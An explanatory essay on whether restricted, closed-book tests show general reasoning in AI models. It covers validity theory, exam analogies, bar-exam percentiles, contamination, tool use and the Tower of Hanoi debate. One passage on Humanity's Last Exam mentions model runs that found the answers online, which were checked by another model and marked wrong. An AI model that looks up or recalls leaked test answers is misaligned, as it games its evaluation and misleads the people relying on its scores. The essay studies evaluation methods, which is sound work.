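# Do closed-book and other restricted tests measure general reasoning in AI systems?

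## The argument from exam conditions and what makes a test valid

A restricted-condition test bars aids the test-taker would normally have, such as books, tools, code, extra time or search. Schools have long set such tests, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now set them too. In a closed-book test, the taker answers without looking anything up, which for an AI model means without the web, documents or other tools. Other restricted tests may ask a system to choose a chess move without looking ahead.

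Many people treat results from restricted tests as evidence about general reasoning, which is the ability to work out answers to unfamiliar problems in many domains, rather than skill or knowledge in one. Some infer from a good result that a system has this ability and could run a company or command an army, while others infer from a bad result that it cannot reason at all. Both inferences come from the way people think about school exams.

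### Why examiners take the calculator away

England has barred calculators from its national mathematics tests for 11-year-olds since 2014. The Standards and Testing Agency's *Administering Paper 1* (2026), the instructions for that year's arithmetic paper, allows each pupil a pen or pencil and a ruler, and forbids calculators and squared paper. The ban followed a government review that ended in 2012. Full Fact's *Will banning calculators raise maths performance?* quotes the review's conclusion that calculators should not be a "substitute" for poor written and mental arithmetic.

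A calculator can substitute for knowing how to divide. Anyone who can press the keys can use one to divide 736 by 32, so a right answer from a pupil with a calculator is weak evidence that the pupil knows how to divide. Without the calculator, there are fewer ways to get 23, and most of them involve dividing.

The ban works indirectly, though. The Department for Education (2014) explained in *New primary school tests will help eradicate illiteracy and innumeracy* that a right answer would earn full marks whatever method the pupil had used. Only pupils with a wrong answer could gain a mark for showing an approved method. Examiners therefore do not check how a pupil reached a right answer, and rely on the exam conditions to rule out unwanted methods.

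### The same argument about AI

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is among those who have compared a test of AI with a mathematics exam. Spelled out in full, the optimistic version of the argument has three steps:

1. **From score to method.** The system did well although the testers had barred certain aids, so it must have reasoned its way to the answers.
2. **From method to general reasoning.** A system that reasons its way through these problems can do the same with unfamiliar problems in many other domains.
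3. **From general reasoning to practical performance.** A system with general reasoning could do demanding practical work, such as running a business or an army.

Nobody would infer this much from a child's arithmetic test. The later steps in the inference are easier to miss with AI systems, partly because people often state only the score and the conclusion.

The pessimistic version is that the system failed, so it cannot reason. This depends on a separate premise, that any system able to reason would have passed under those conditions.

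### Language models, tools and search

What counts as an aid depends on how the system works. A language model is a program trained to predict the next word in a sequence. Kearns (2025) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that large models have billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and learn from massive collections of internet text. A model answers a question by generating one word, or piece of a word, at a time and adding it to the text so far. Its parameters contain whatever the model retained from training, so a closed-book test removes access to outside sources but not to that retained material.

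Written reasoning, also known as chain of thought, consists of the intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer. The model predicts each word from the text before it, including the words it has already written. It can therefore use a partial result it has written down in the rest of the calculation, much as a pupil uses scrap paper.

Tools are separate programs that the model can call. The model writes a request, such as a web query or a few lines of code, then other software carries it out and inserts the result into the text, and the model continues. A model that runs code leaves the arithmetic to something else, as a pupil with a calculator does, but unlike the pupil it has to write the program first, and for some problems that is most of the difficulty.

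In games, "search" means working through possible moves, not looking things up. The program lists the legal moves in the current position, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own replies to those, and so on to some depth. It scores the positions at the end and picks the move that leaves it best off if the opponent also plays well. With about 30 legal moves in each position, two moves by each side give about 810,000 lines of play (30⁴), and three moves by each side give about 729 million.

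In brute-force search, a program chooses a move by examining a very large number of possible continuations, while in search-free play it chooses from the current position without explicitly examining any. Search may not be an aid in the way a calculator is, since human players also look ahead, though at far fewer positions.

### Validity belongs to an interpretation

Psychologists were studying how test scores relate to abilities long before AI researchers had benchmarks, their standard sets of test questions. Validity, the psychologists' central term, is the degree to which evidence supports a stated interpretation or use of a test score. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) wrote in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether a test is valid without saying for what, because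 the same scores can support one inference but not another.

A test has criterion validity if its scores correlate with performance on the outcome one cares about, such as success at a job. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an employer who doesn't care whether workers can manipulate blocks, but who may still use a block test because the scores predict something that matters to the business. The employer can check this without a theory of what the test measures, by giving people the test, measuring their work separately, and computing the correlation.

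Construct validity is whether a test measures the ability it is said to measure. It becomes the issue when no single outcome would settle whether a test does this, as with anxiety or reasoning. If many pupils do badly on a school mathematics test, and a teacher who watches them work finds that they are misreading the questions, their low scores no longer show that they are weak at mathematics. Cronbach and Meehl consider watching people work one of the best informal checks on what a test measures. They cite a study which found that a US Navy aptitude test drew on two abilities, spatial visualisation and mathematical reasoning.

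They also discuss coaching, which in AI corresponds to training a model on problems like those in a test. If coaching raises a pupil's scores and schoolwork together, the test is still a valid measure of intellectual functioning. If it raises only the scores, the test is a poor measure of that ability.

In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, Kane (1990) turned these ideas into a procedure. One writes out each inference between the score and the conclusion, and the assumptions behind it, then looks for evidence on the most doubtful assumptions. Because the argument is only as strong as its weakest parts, more support for an assumption everybody already accepts adds little.

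Kane's running example is a college that uses an algebra test to decide which students may start calculus and which must first take a remedial course. The college assumes that calculus requires algebra, that the test measures the algebra needed, and that the pass mark is set at the right level. It also assumes, usually without saying so, that the remedial course works.

Some links in such a chain are more basic than others. If the test turns out to demand too much reading, it is a doubtful measure of algebra, and the conclusion about readiness for calculus loses its support. But if students with low scores do fine in calculus because the lecturer teaches the algebra along the way, the college should stop using the test for placement, even though it may still be a good measure of algebra.

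The argument about AI has the same structure. Its first two steps, from score to method and from method to general reasoning, are claims about construct validity. The step to practical performance is a claim about criterion validity, and it can be false even if the first two are true. The block test shows that the reverse is also possible, since a score might predict success at some job without measuring anything that should be called reasoning.

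For schoolchildren, there is at least some evidence about later exam results. The same Department for Education announcement reported that 83% of pupils who reached the expected standard in English and mathematics at 11 went on to gain at least five good grades, including those two subjects, in the exams that English pupils take at about 16. It gave no figure for pupils who fell short of the standard, which we would need to judge how well the tests predict later grades. These pupils took their exams in 2013, so they had sat the earlier tests before the calculator ban. Kane warns that a change in testing procedure may call for new evidence that the scores are still comparable, and testing an AI system instead of a child seems a bigger change. The figures describe how abilities go together in children, and an AI system may combine them quite differently.

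### How a restriction can go wrong

A restriction can still leave test-takers a substitute for the skill being tested. If a pupil has seen the exam paper beforehand and learned the answers, taking away the calculator doesn't stop the pupil from reciting them. For language models, the equivalent is contamination, the presence of test questions or near copies in a model's training data. Banning web access doesn't help, because the answers are already in the model's parameters. Kearns lists contamination, along with mistakes in the answer key, among the reasons a benchmark score can misrepresent a model's capabilities.

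A restriction can also take away something that is part of the ability being tested. Most people use paper for long division, and few teachers would say that a pupil who needs it cannot divide. In *Individual differences in strategy use on division problems*, Hickendorff, Van Putten and colleagues (2010) gave 362 Dutch pupils, about 12 years old, hard division problems and let them choose between mental and written calculation. They then gave the pupils parallel problems that required written calculation. Pupils who had done a problem in their heads did better on its counterpart when they had to use paper. The written round always came second, so practice may explain part of the gain, but even when pupils could choose, written calculation was usually more accurate, especially among weaker pupils.

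The researchers chose not to run a round without paper because they thought it would frustrate too many of the children. Such a round would have tested memory for intermediate results as well as division skill.

The two errors weaken different inferences, as some invented figures show. Suppose a teacher thinks there is a 50% chance that a pupil can do long division, and revises that figure after the pupil takes a test. If the pupil passes, the new probability is the pass rate among pupils with the skill, divided by the sum of that rate and the pass rate among pupils without it. If the pupil fails, the same formula applies with failure rates.

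| Test conditions | Pass rate, can divide | Pass rate, cannot divide | Probability of ability after a pass | Probability of ability after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator allowed | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| Calculator barred, paper allowed | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Calculator barred, answers leaked | 95% | 70% | 58% | 14% |
| Calculator and paper barred | 30% | 3% | 91% | 42% |

If the answers have leaked, a pass barely raises the teacher's estimate that the student has the ability above 50%, though a fail is still informative. If the student has no paper, a pass is strong evidence of ability, but a fail is weak evidence against it. So someone who argues from an AI system's good score should worry most about whether the system could still use a substitute for reasoning, and someone who argues from a bad score should worry most about whether the testers took away the system's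 equivalent of paper.

Examiners face the same problem when they give aids to pupils with disabilities. These aids are meant to make scores depend less on factors irrelevant to the ability being tested, according to the National Research Council's *Keeping Score for All* (2004). Ketterlin-Geller (2004), an education researcher, distinguishes changes that leave the measured ability alone from changes that substantially alter it. The same aid can do either, depending on the test. Reading a mathematics question aloud may be harmless, but *Validity Issues in Accommodating Reading Tests* reports a concern that reading a passage aloud turns a test of reading comprehension into one of listening.

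Permitted and prohibited help can be very similar. In England's arithmetic test, STA lets a teacher read out the words and numbers in a question but not the mathematical symbols, because the name of a symbol might give away what to do.

### Three views of restriction

One view is that restricting a test isolates reasoning. BBC News' *Government bans calculators from primary maths tests* reports that the minister defended the English ban with a classroom version of this argument, saying children should be confident with the basic operations before they use a calculator. Applied to AI, the argument is that when a system finds the answer on a web page, the credit belongs to whoever wrote the page. Tools may also be missing or wrong, and then it matters whether the system can manage alone, or at least notice an absurd result. However, it is hard to decide what counts as the system alone. A pupil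 and a calculator are clearly separate, but a developer can build a calculator into an AI system, and whether it is then an aid or part of the system is largely a matter of definition.

Others hold that tests should assess the system together with its tools. Christine Blower, then head of a teachers' union, told BBC News that deciding which tool and method to use for a problem is an important skill, and a complete ban on calculators leaves that skill out. Terezinha Nunes, an Oxford professor of educational studies, argued in the University of Oxford's *Banning calculators in primary schools a ‘backward step’, academics warn* (2014) that without calculators the tests would examine calculation more and mathematical reasoning less.

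AI researchers have sometimes agreed in practice. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, mentions one set of school word problems whose creators gave their model a calculator so that arithmetic errors would not obscure its reasoning. And no firm that uses such a system would take its tools away. But a good score for a model and its tools together does not show which of them produced it. That matters when the tools change or a problem comes up that has no tool.

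On the remaining view, neither kind of test supports a conclusion until there is evidence for using it in that particular way. This is Kane's position applied to AI, and a study of calculators in tests gives it some support. *Subtracting calculators from maths tests doesn’t add up* (Stacey, 2014) describes a research foundation's study of a 30-question mathematics test that had allowed calculators. The foundation gave the test without calculators to a new sample of pupils of equivalent ability. The average score went up slightly, and pupils did significantly worse on only two questions. On that test, at least, the calculator had done little that pupils couldn't do without it, which few people on either side of the dispute would have guessed.

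The objection to this view is that collecting separate evidence for every use is slow, and Kane concedes that checking assumptions could go on forever. People also want to predict how a system will do on work it has not yet been given. Cronbach and Meehl thought that practical users of tests must rely on fairly general constructs for such predictions, and general reasoning is among the most general.

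## Exams written for people and given to language models

Medical schools have compared open-book and closed-book exams for decades, and on the whole the results have been similar. The standard review, *Comparing Open-Book and Closed-Book Examinations* by Durning, Dong and colleagues (2016), covers 37 studies. According to *Evolving Assessment in Medical Education*, it found that students did about equally well in both formats. This suggests that taking away the books does not make an exam a much better measure of understanding.

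The books may still have helped. Durning and colleagues found signs that students prepare more thoroughly for closed-book exams, which may offset much of the help a book would have given. They found too little evidence to justify using only one of the two formats. A newer meta-analysis, *STEM exam performance*, did find that students scored higher with books than without, by an average of 5.91 marks (95% confidence interval 2.79 to 9.04).

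An average gain is weak evidence that the books changed who did well, because the ranking stays the same if every student gains six marks. There is some evidence that open-book exams also identify weak students. *Evolving Assessment in Medical Education* describes a study in which most students who scored below average on an open-book exam also got low ratings for their command of medical information from the family doctors supervising them.

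Besides measuring what people know, closed-book tests help them learn by making them recall things from memory. In the field experiment *Open-Book Versus Closed-Book Tests in University Classes*, students who had taken closed-book practice tests later got 61% of the related exam questions right, against 48% for those who had practised with books. The exam had only nine such questions and 51 students took it, so the size of the effect is uncertain. This reason for banning books doesn't apply to language models, because their parameters normally stay fixed during a test.

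### Do licensing exams predict later work?

Researchers have compared scores on at least one closed-book exam, the US Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), with patient deaths. Norcini, Boulet and colleagues (2014) studied about 61,000 hospital stays in Pennsylvania for heart attacks and heart failure. The doctors in charge had all trained abroad and had taken the USMLE, often many years before. After adjusting for how ill the patients were and for features of the doctors and hospitals, the researchers found that each extra point on one part of the exam was associated with 0.2% lower mortality. A score one standard deviation higher, about 20 points, was associated with about 4% lower mortality.

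These percentages are relative. If 50 of every 1,000 patients would otherwise die, 4% fewer deaths means 2 fewer. That matters a good deal across a health system, but it would be hard to notice in one doctor's practice.

*Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* attributed 5% of the variability in patients' likelihood of dying to differences between physicians and 12% to differences between hospitals. Even an exam that captured everything relevant about a doctor could therefore account for only about 5% of that variability.

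In Britain, *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* also linked low marks in two postgraduate medical exams to later disciplinary sanctions. It notes that Norcini and colleagues, in the American study, imply a causal link without directly arguing for one, and that nobody can randomly assign patients to doctors to test it. Both studies leave out people who failed and never practised, so they probably understate how well the exams separate good candidates from bad ones.

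There is evidence of criterion validity, though the effect is modest. All the evidence comes from people who completed medical school and supervised hospital work before treating patients alone, training that a language model with the same exam score has not had. An exam score can predict a doctor's results partly because it correlates with qualities the exam doesn't test, such as diligence on the wards.

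### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The best-known exam result for a language model came in March 2023, when OpenAI announced that its new model GPT-4 had passed a simulated version of the bar exam that American law graduates take to qualify as lawyers. It scored around the top 10% of test-takers, according to OpenAI, while its predecessor had scored around the bottom 10%.

A percentile is the share of some group that scored lower, so it depends on who is in the group. The figure for GPT-4 relied on score data from February sittings of the exam in Illinois. Many people who take the exam in February failed it in July, and they tend to score lower than July candidates. Eric Martínez pointed this out in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2023) and recalculated the percentile for other groups. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a study of smaller models on the same exam, reports that GPT-4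 fell to the 68th percentile among July test-takers. Among people who had passed, it was slightly below the 50th percentile.

The last drop occurs because the comparison group no longer includes people who failed. Suppose that 100 people sit the exam in July, 68 of them score below GPT-4, and 40 fail. GPT-4 passed, so all 40 who failed are among the 68. Only 28 of the 60 who passed scored below GPT-4, so the same score puts it at the 47th percentile of that group.

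The right comparison group depends on the claim. The pass mark is enough to show that GPT-4 would probably have passed. Whether it matched a typical new lawyer on the exam should be judged against people who passed, and by that comparison it roughly did on the exam as a whole. The claim that it beat nine in ten candidates had no good basis.

The written papers mattered more than the choice of sitting. Half of the marks come from multiple-choice questions and the rest from essays and practical tasks, such as drafting a memo from a supplied file of documents. On the written papers alone, Martínez put GPT-4 at about the 15th percentile of people who had passed. He reproduced its multiple-choice score but doubted whether the essays had been graded as official examiners would grade them. Lawyers write for a living, so the written result is more relevant to legal work than the overall one.

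*Caveat Lector* (2024), a commentary on language models in legal practice, argued that outsiders couldn't tell what GPT-4's pass meant because OpenAI had not disclosed what was in the model's training data. It also argued that a single pass gave limited insight into how the model would handle a client's problem. It still called the result impressive, because some of the tasks required memos on complicated facts.

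The mistakes in interpreting GPT-4's score didn't depend on how good the model was. Current models are far stronger, but their percentiles could be inflated in the same way, and a high exam mark would still leave their legal work untested.

### Medical knowledge and medical advice

A randomised experiment tested more directly whether exam knowledge makes a model useful. Bean, Payne and colleagues released the study in 2025 as *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, and *Nature Medicine* published it in 2026. They gave 1,298 people in Britain short descriptions of medical situations from a set of ten written by doctors. Each participant had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, from looking after oneself at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers assigned some participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+)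 and told the rest to use whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

The researchers also gave the descriptions directly to the models. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%, no better than people without the models.

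Much of the loss happened in the conversation. Users often left out details the model needed, and the model's replies often mixed a correct suggestion with wrong ones, so users had to choose between them. An exam question removes most of this difficulty because its writer has already chosen and described the symptoms that matter. A person with a headache may not know that a stiff neck is worth mentioning.

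Bean, Payne and colleagues found that neither the models' scores on medical exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients would have predicted the failure. This is evidence against the exam's criterion validity for this use, but it leaves open whether the models were reasoning about medicine, since they may have reasoned well about the facts they had. All three models are now old, and a newer one that asks better questions could close much of the gap.

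In a more recent study, *MentalHospital* (2026), 12 language models, 14 medical trainees and 8 experts interviewed virtual patients in a simulated psychiatric hospital. On five objective measures of clinical competence, trainees beat the strongest specialised medical model, Baichuan-M2, by an average of about 27 percentage points, and experts beat it by about 37. On subjective ratings, the best models scored higher than the experts for expressed empathy, diagnostic rigour and appropriateness of treatment, but the experts were better at conducting the interview. The patients were simulated, and Bean, Payne and colleagues had found that simulated patients were a poor guide to real users. Still, the models again did relatively well at working from the information they had and less well at getting information from patients.

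### Why the same question can test different things

Exam writers assume that candidates haven't already seen the questions, have limited memory, and find long calculations tedious. All of these assumptions can be false for a language model, even if it breaks none of the exam's rules.

Past exam papers and their answers are all over the internet, so a language model may have seen them in training. A clean test needs questions written after the training data was collected, but even recent questions can fall within the training period. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models reports a score of 91.33% without tools on mathematics problems taken from research papers posted in June 2026. The model's training data also ran to June 2026, and the company says it cannot rule out that some of the papers were in it.

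OpenAI has published a more informative check, though on a computer-security test rather than a human exam. In ExploitBench, a model must turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model of that name, reports that the model scored 100%. Because older vulnerabilities might have been in the training data, OpenAI built a second version from ones discovered in the previous three months, and the model scored 39.0%. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5% on the first version and 5.5% on the second.

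Contamination may not explain the whole drop, because newer vulnerabilities may be harder to exploit. Whatever the cause, the perfect score was not a reliable predictor of performance on new vulnerabilities. GPT-6 Astra's ability was still real, since it found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities during the second test.

Even if it has never seen the exam questions, a model remembers far more than a person does. An examiner who asks law students about an obscure exception to a rule is usually testing their wider understanding of the subject. Students have limited time, so one who knows the exception has probably studied the whole subject and understood how the rules fit together. Recall of the exception is much weaker evidence of that understanding in a model trained on a large part of the internet, because the model might know the exception and still misapply the main rule.

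According to a commentary from the University of Sydney (2026), people who cram for an exam gain some understanding, while tuning a model for a benchmark only makes it better at that benchmark. This seems too strong as a general claim, since training on one set of problems can improve a model's work on others, though how much it does so has to be measured.

Exam writers also choose numbers with pupils in mind. *Measuring what Matters*, a benchmark review by Bean, Kearns and colleagues, gives the example of exams taken without calculators. Problems in these exams use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's results on them may not predict how it would do with larger numbers.

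The convenient numbers can also allow a shortcut. Suppose an exam asks for two positive whole numbers that add up to 41 and multiply to 420. The examiner wants pupils to set up a quadratic equation, and has chosen numbers that give a neat answer, 20 and 21. But only 20 pairs of positive whole numbers add up to 41. Trying them all would be tedious for a pupil, but a program could do it instantly, and a language model might list the pairs or just recognise the product. If the total were 41.3 and the question didn't ask for whole numbers, trying pairs would no longer work, though the algebra would be the same.

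Human exams also leave out skills that every candidate has, such as counting the mugs in a photograph. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions of about this difficulty, arranged in groups of four closely related questions. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to succeed consistently across a whole group. Failures of visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers.

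A model can do very well on an exam for specialists and still occasionally fail at something a child could do. This is a problem for anyone who infers general reasoning from the specialist exam. But the errors don't prove that the model can't reason, since most of them come from misreading pictures, and a person with poor eyesight would make similar ones.

### Whether AI systems should sit human exams at all

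*Measuring what Matters* found that similar problems were common across AI benchmarks. Its 29 expert reviewers looked at what each benchmark was supposed to measure, which tasks it used, how its creators scored the answers, and what conclusions they drew. Many creators claimed to measure something like reasoning without defining it clearly. Only about 16% of the benchmarks included statistical tests or uncertainty estimates in their model comparisons, so readers often couldn't tell whether a small lead was luck. The review's recommendations included defining the ability being tested, keeping unrelated skills out of the task, checking for contamination, and examining models' errors.

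Some researchers want to go further than these repairs. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people should stop evaluating AI with human tests and build tests specifically for AI. Psychologists develop a test from a theory about some trait and calibrate it on a particular population, using people's answers to learn which questions go together. An intelligence score has meaning because it can be compared with the scores of thousands of other people, and because people who do well on one kind of question tend to do well on the others. If something outside that population takes the test, there is no evidence that its score measures the same trait.

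Several of the same researchers reported in 2023 that language models taking personality tests often agreed with both a statement and its opposite, for example that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. Psychologists include such pairs because a person who answers carefully will normally accept one and reject the other. If a model accepts both, averaging its answers into an extraversion score makes little sense.

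The best argument for giving models exams written for people is that a shared exam allows direct comparison. A hospital that wants to know whether a model or a junior doctor reads test results more accurately should give both the same ones. A test built only for AI could rank one model above another, but it wouldn't show how either compares with the people now doing the work. It would also start with no record of predicting anything, while a licensing exam at least has one for people.

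This reply is right about performance. If the questions were new to the model, we can say that it answered more of them correctly than 68% of July candidates without relying on a theory of intelligence. Concluding that the model therefore has the same underlying abilities as those candidates is a claim about traits, and Sühr and colleagues are right that evidence for such a claim has to come from AI systems themselves. Their position seems strongest for intelligence and personality tests, which exist only to measure traits, and weaker for exams made up of tasks that people want done.

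### Humanity's Last Exam, with and without tools

Humanity's Last Exam avoids some of these problems because it was written for AI, though in the style of an academic exam. Its 2,500 questions cover dozens of subjects and are meant to be hard even for specialists and impossible to answer with a quick web search. Developers run it both closed-book and with tools, so comparing the scores shows how banning tools affects performance.

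Anthropic's *System Card* gives results for three models, with and without tools. The tools let a model search the web, open pages and run code. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam and used another model to check the records for runs that had found the answers online. Anthropic marked confirmed cases as wrong.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 |
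| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 |

Banning tools widens the gaps between these three models but doesn't change their ranking. The best model leads the third by 4.3 percentage points without tools and by 1.4 with them, because the weaker models gain more from tools. With 2,500 questions, the margin of error on a single score is about plus or minus 2 points, so the 0.2-point difference between Fable 5 and Opus 5 with tools is too small to show which is better.

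The gains are small, as one would expect if the questions can't be looked up. The study that took calculators away from a mathematics test had much the same result. Banning tools matters far more on other tests. On Chartography, which tests how well models read specialised charts, Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% without tools and 86.2% when it could crop the image and run code. The same three Claude models again ranked in the same order with and without tools, but the gap between first and third shrank from 13 points without them to about 3 with them. Cropping may mainly help a model see the chart clearly, rather than give it the answer.

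For the newest models, developers have mostly published scores with tools. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists scores with tools of 74.2% for that model, 67.7% for Claude Opus 5.5, 65.6% for Fable 5.1 and 57.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's announcement gives the same score with tools for GPT-6 Astra. Google DeepMind leaves the exam out of its results table for Gemini 4. Three models from one company provide little evidence, and banning tools might well change the ranking of models from different companies, since some developers put more work than others into training models to use tools.

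Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, has retired the full exam from its main index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes the replacement, a set of 1,000 questions from the exam that models answer without tools. Half are classed as reasoning and half as knowledge. Scoring the halves separately could show whether a model's result depends mainly on recall, which a single closed-book score cannot show.

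Refusals also affect the result. Fable 5 has safeguards that make it refuse some questions on sensitive subjects, and *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that it scored 53% on the exam despite refusing 9% of the questions. If the refusals counted as wrong answers, it correctly answered about 58% of the questions it attempted. This 5-point difference is about as large as the effect of the tools, and it has nothing to do with what the model knows or how well it reasons.

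Scores on the exam are also only loosely related to scores on tests that resemble paid work. In Anthropic's comparison, GPT-6 Astra trails Fable 5.1 by 8.4 points on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, but leads it by 9.2 points on FrontierSWE, a set of very long software-engineering tasks, and by 10 points on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows. Fable 5.1 leads by 9.5 points on AA-Briefcase, a test of office-style knowledge work. Someone choosing a model for one of these jobs would learn more from trying models on the job than from their scores on the exam, with or without tools.

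## The Tower of Hanoi without code

Good exam results have often led people to expect too much of language models. In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that models did badly on tests built on simple puzzles, and many readers took this as proof that the models could not reason at all. Most of the argument that followed was about one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi.

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The stack starts on the first peg, with the largest disc at the bottom. The player must move it to the third peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

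### Why eight discs need 255 moves

The usual solution is recursive, which means it solves a large puzzle by first solving a smaller one of the same kind. To move eight discs, a solver moves the top seven to the middle peg, moves the largest disc to the third peg, and then moves the seven onto it. Moving seven discs works the same way with a stack of six, and so on down to a single disc, which takes one move.

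If T(n) is the number of moves for n discs, then T(1) = 1 and T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1. This gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and, in general, 2ⁿ − 1. No shorter solution exists, because the largest disc can't move until all the others are on one spare peg, and they must all then move from that peg onto the largest disc. Eight discs therefore need 255 moves, ten need 1,023, and twenty need 1,048,575.

Each move takes very little thought. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), which includes the puzzle among its tests, gives a rule for finding the right disc without looking at the pegs. The position of the last 1 in the binary move number, counting from the right, shows which disc to move, counting from the smallest. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, where the last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disc moves. A long Hanoi puzzle is more tedious than difficult, and the main risk is losing one's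 place.

### What Apple's researchers found

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to produce long written reasoning before they answer. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results with reasoning on and off, and compared DeepSeek-R1 to DeepSeek-V3, a similar model without the reasoning training. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. They chose puzzles partly to avoid contamination and partly because they could make a puzzle larger without changing its rules.

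There were three other puzzles. In checker jumping, red and blue pieces in a row must swap sides by sliding and jumping. Blocks world involves rearranging stacks of blocks. In river crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

Claude and DeepSeek could write up to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt, but they couldn't run code. Each model made 25 attempts at each size of puzzle. The researchers' software checked every move, and a single illegal move meant failure.

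On small puzzles, the models without extra reasoning did at least as well as the reasoning models. On medium ones the reasoning models did better, and beyond a certain size every model's accuracy fell to about zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, but it solved fewer than 80% of puzzles with seven and almost none with eight. It also failed at river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left.

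The researchers then put the recursive algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi into the prompt. Accuracy didn't improve, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. This surprised them, since following a method should take less work than discovering one. They concluded that the models lacked reasoning abilities that generalise beyond a certain complexity.

If a model already knew the algorithm, giving it another copy wouldn't help. Shojaee and colleagues answered this objection by repeating the experiment with checker jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and got a similar result. But the algorithm they supplied there was a backtracking search, which tries a move and undoes it if it leads nowhere. A model that followed it faithfully by hand would still have to explore many dead ends, so the second experiment is weaker evidence than the first that models can't follow instructions.

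### Marcus's defence of the ban on code

The study impressed Gary Marcus. In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, he called it embarrassing that language models could not reliably solve the puzzle. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had solved it with a program in 1957, and Marcus thought a bright, patient seven-year-old could learn to solve it. He conceded that many people make mistakes with eight discs.

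Critics soon pointed out that the models could solve the puzzle by writing a program. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus responded by comparing the test to a mathematics exam. A calculus teacher who asks students to integrate by hand presumably knows the answer already and wants to find out whether they understand the concepts, even if a student complains that software gives the answer instantly. Apple's researchers similarly wanted to see how models explore solutions unaided. Marcus argued that a model can retrieve the right code from the web without understanding it, and that such code is less useful when the problem is new or conditions keep changing.

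Marcus also counted the models' success with code as support for his long-held view that AI needs to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, since code consists of such symbols and rules.

Shojaee and colleagues used the same exam comparison in a revised version of their paper. They added that a model which can't reliably carry out a series of steps can hardly be expected to write complex code or coordinate several tools.

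Marcus also asked why anyone would expect a model that can't reliably execute something as basic as Hanoi to handle the fog of war in military strategy or the many unknowns in molecular biology.

The exam comparison is a good reason to take the software away, but it doesn't establish what a failure means. A teacher who wanted to know whether a student understood integration wouldn't set a problem with 255 lines of working and give no marks if the student slipped in line 40. Apple's main score included no credit for the method, although even England's arithmetic test for 11-year-olds can award a mark for it when the answer is wrong.

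Marcus also argued that machines should do better than people, since calculators don't make arithmetic errors. This second standard, which doesn't fit well with his first, is about reliability, and Simon's program would have met it without understanding anything. So a perfect score wouldn't have shown that a model understood the puzzle, and a failure by this standard shows only that the model is unreliable.

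The doubt about military strategy assumes that a system that fails at general reasoning will also perform poorly in practice. This inference has some merit for work in which one unnoticed mistake ruins everything. But commanders don't plan campaigns by reciting hundreds of exact moves without a computer, and the puzzle has no opponent or hidden information. Testing whether AI systems can plan military strategy therefore requires tests of military judgement.

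### Which of the replies hold up

In the most widely shared reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) estimated that each move takes about 10 tokens to write. At that rate, a solution for 13 discs would need about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 allowed, so a model would fail however well it understood the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues later removed the puzzles with more than 12 discs.

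The token limit can't explain the failures with eight discs, though, because 255 moves take only about 2,550 tokens. Marcus made this objection, and Lawsen accepts in the corrected version that the collapse comes well before the limit.

Lawsen credits Claude Opus, a language model, with writing most of the reply, and The Decoder reported that he later described it as a joke full of errors. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, complained that people were still passing it around as a serious refutation. The reply was only partly a joke, since Lawsen had run some experiments and one of his main criticisms was correct.

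That criticism concerned the river-crossing puzzle, which has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three. The original study had counted the models' failures on those unsolvable puzzles against them. Shojaee and colleagues now consider only puzzles with fewer pairs, and point out that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards anyway.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable crossings. It had little trouble with the small puzzles that use a two-person boat, including the three-pair puzzle that the models Apple tested had failed to solve. It also solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three. With a boat for four, two pairs can repeatedly cross together and send one pair back with the boat, so adding pairs makes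 the puzzle longer but not harder.

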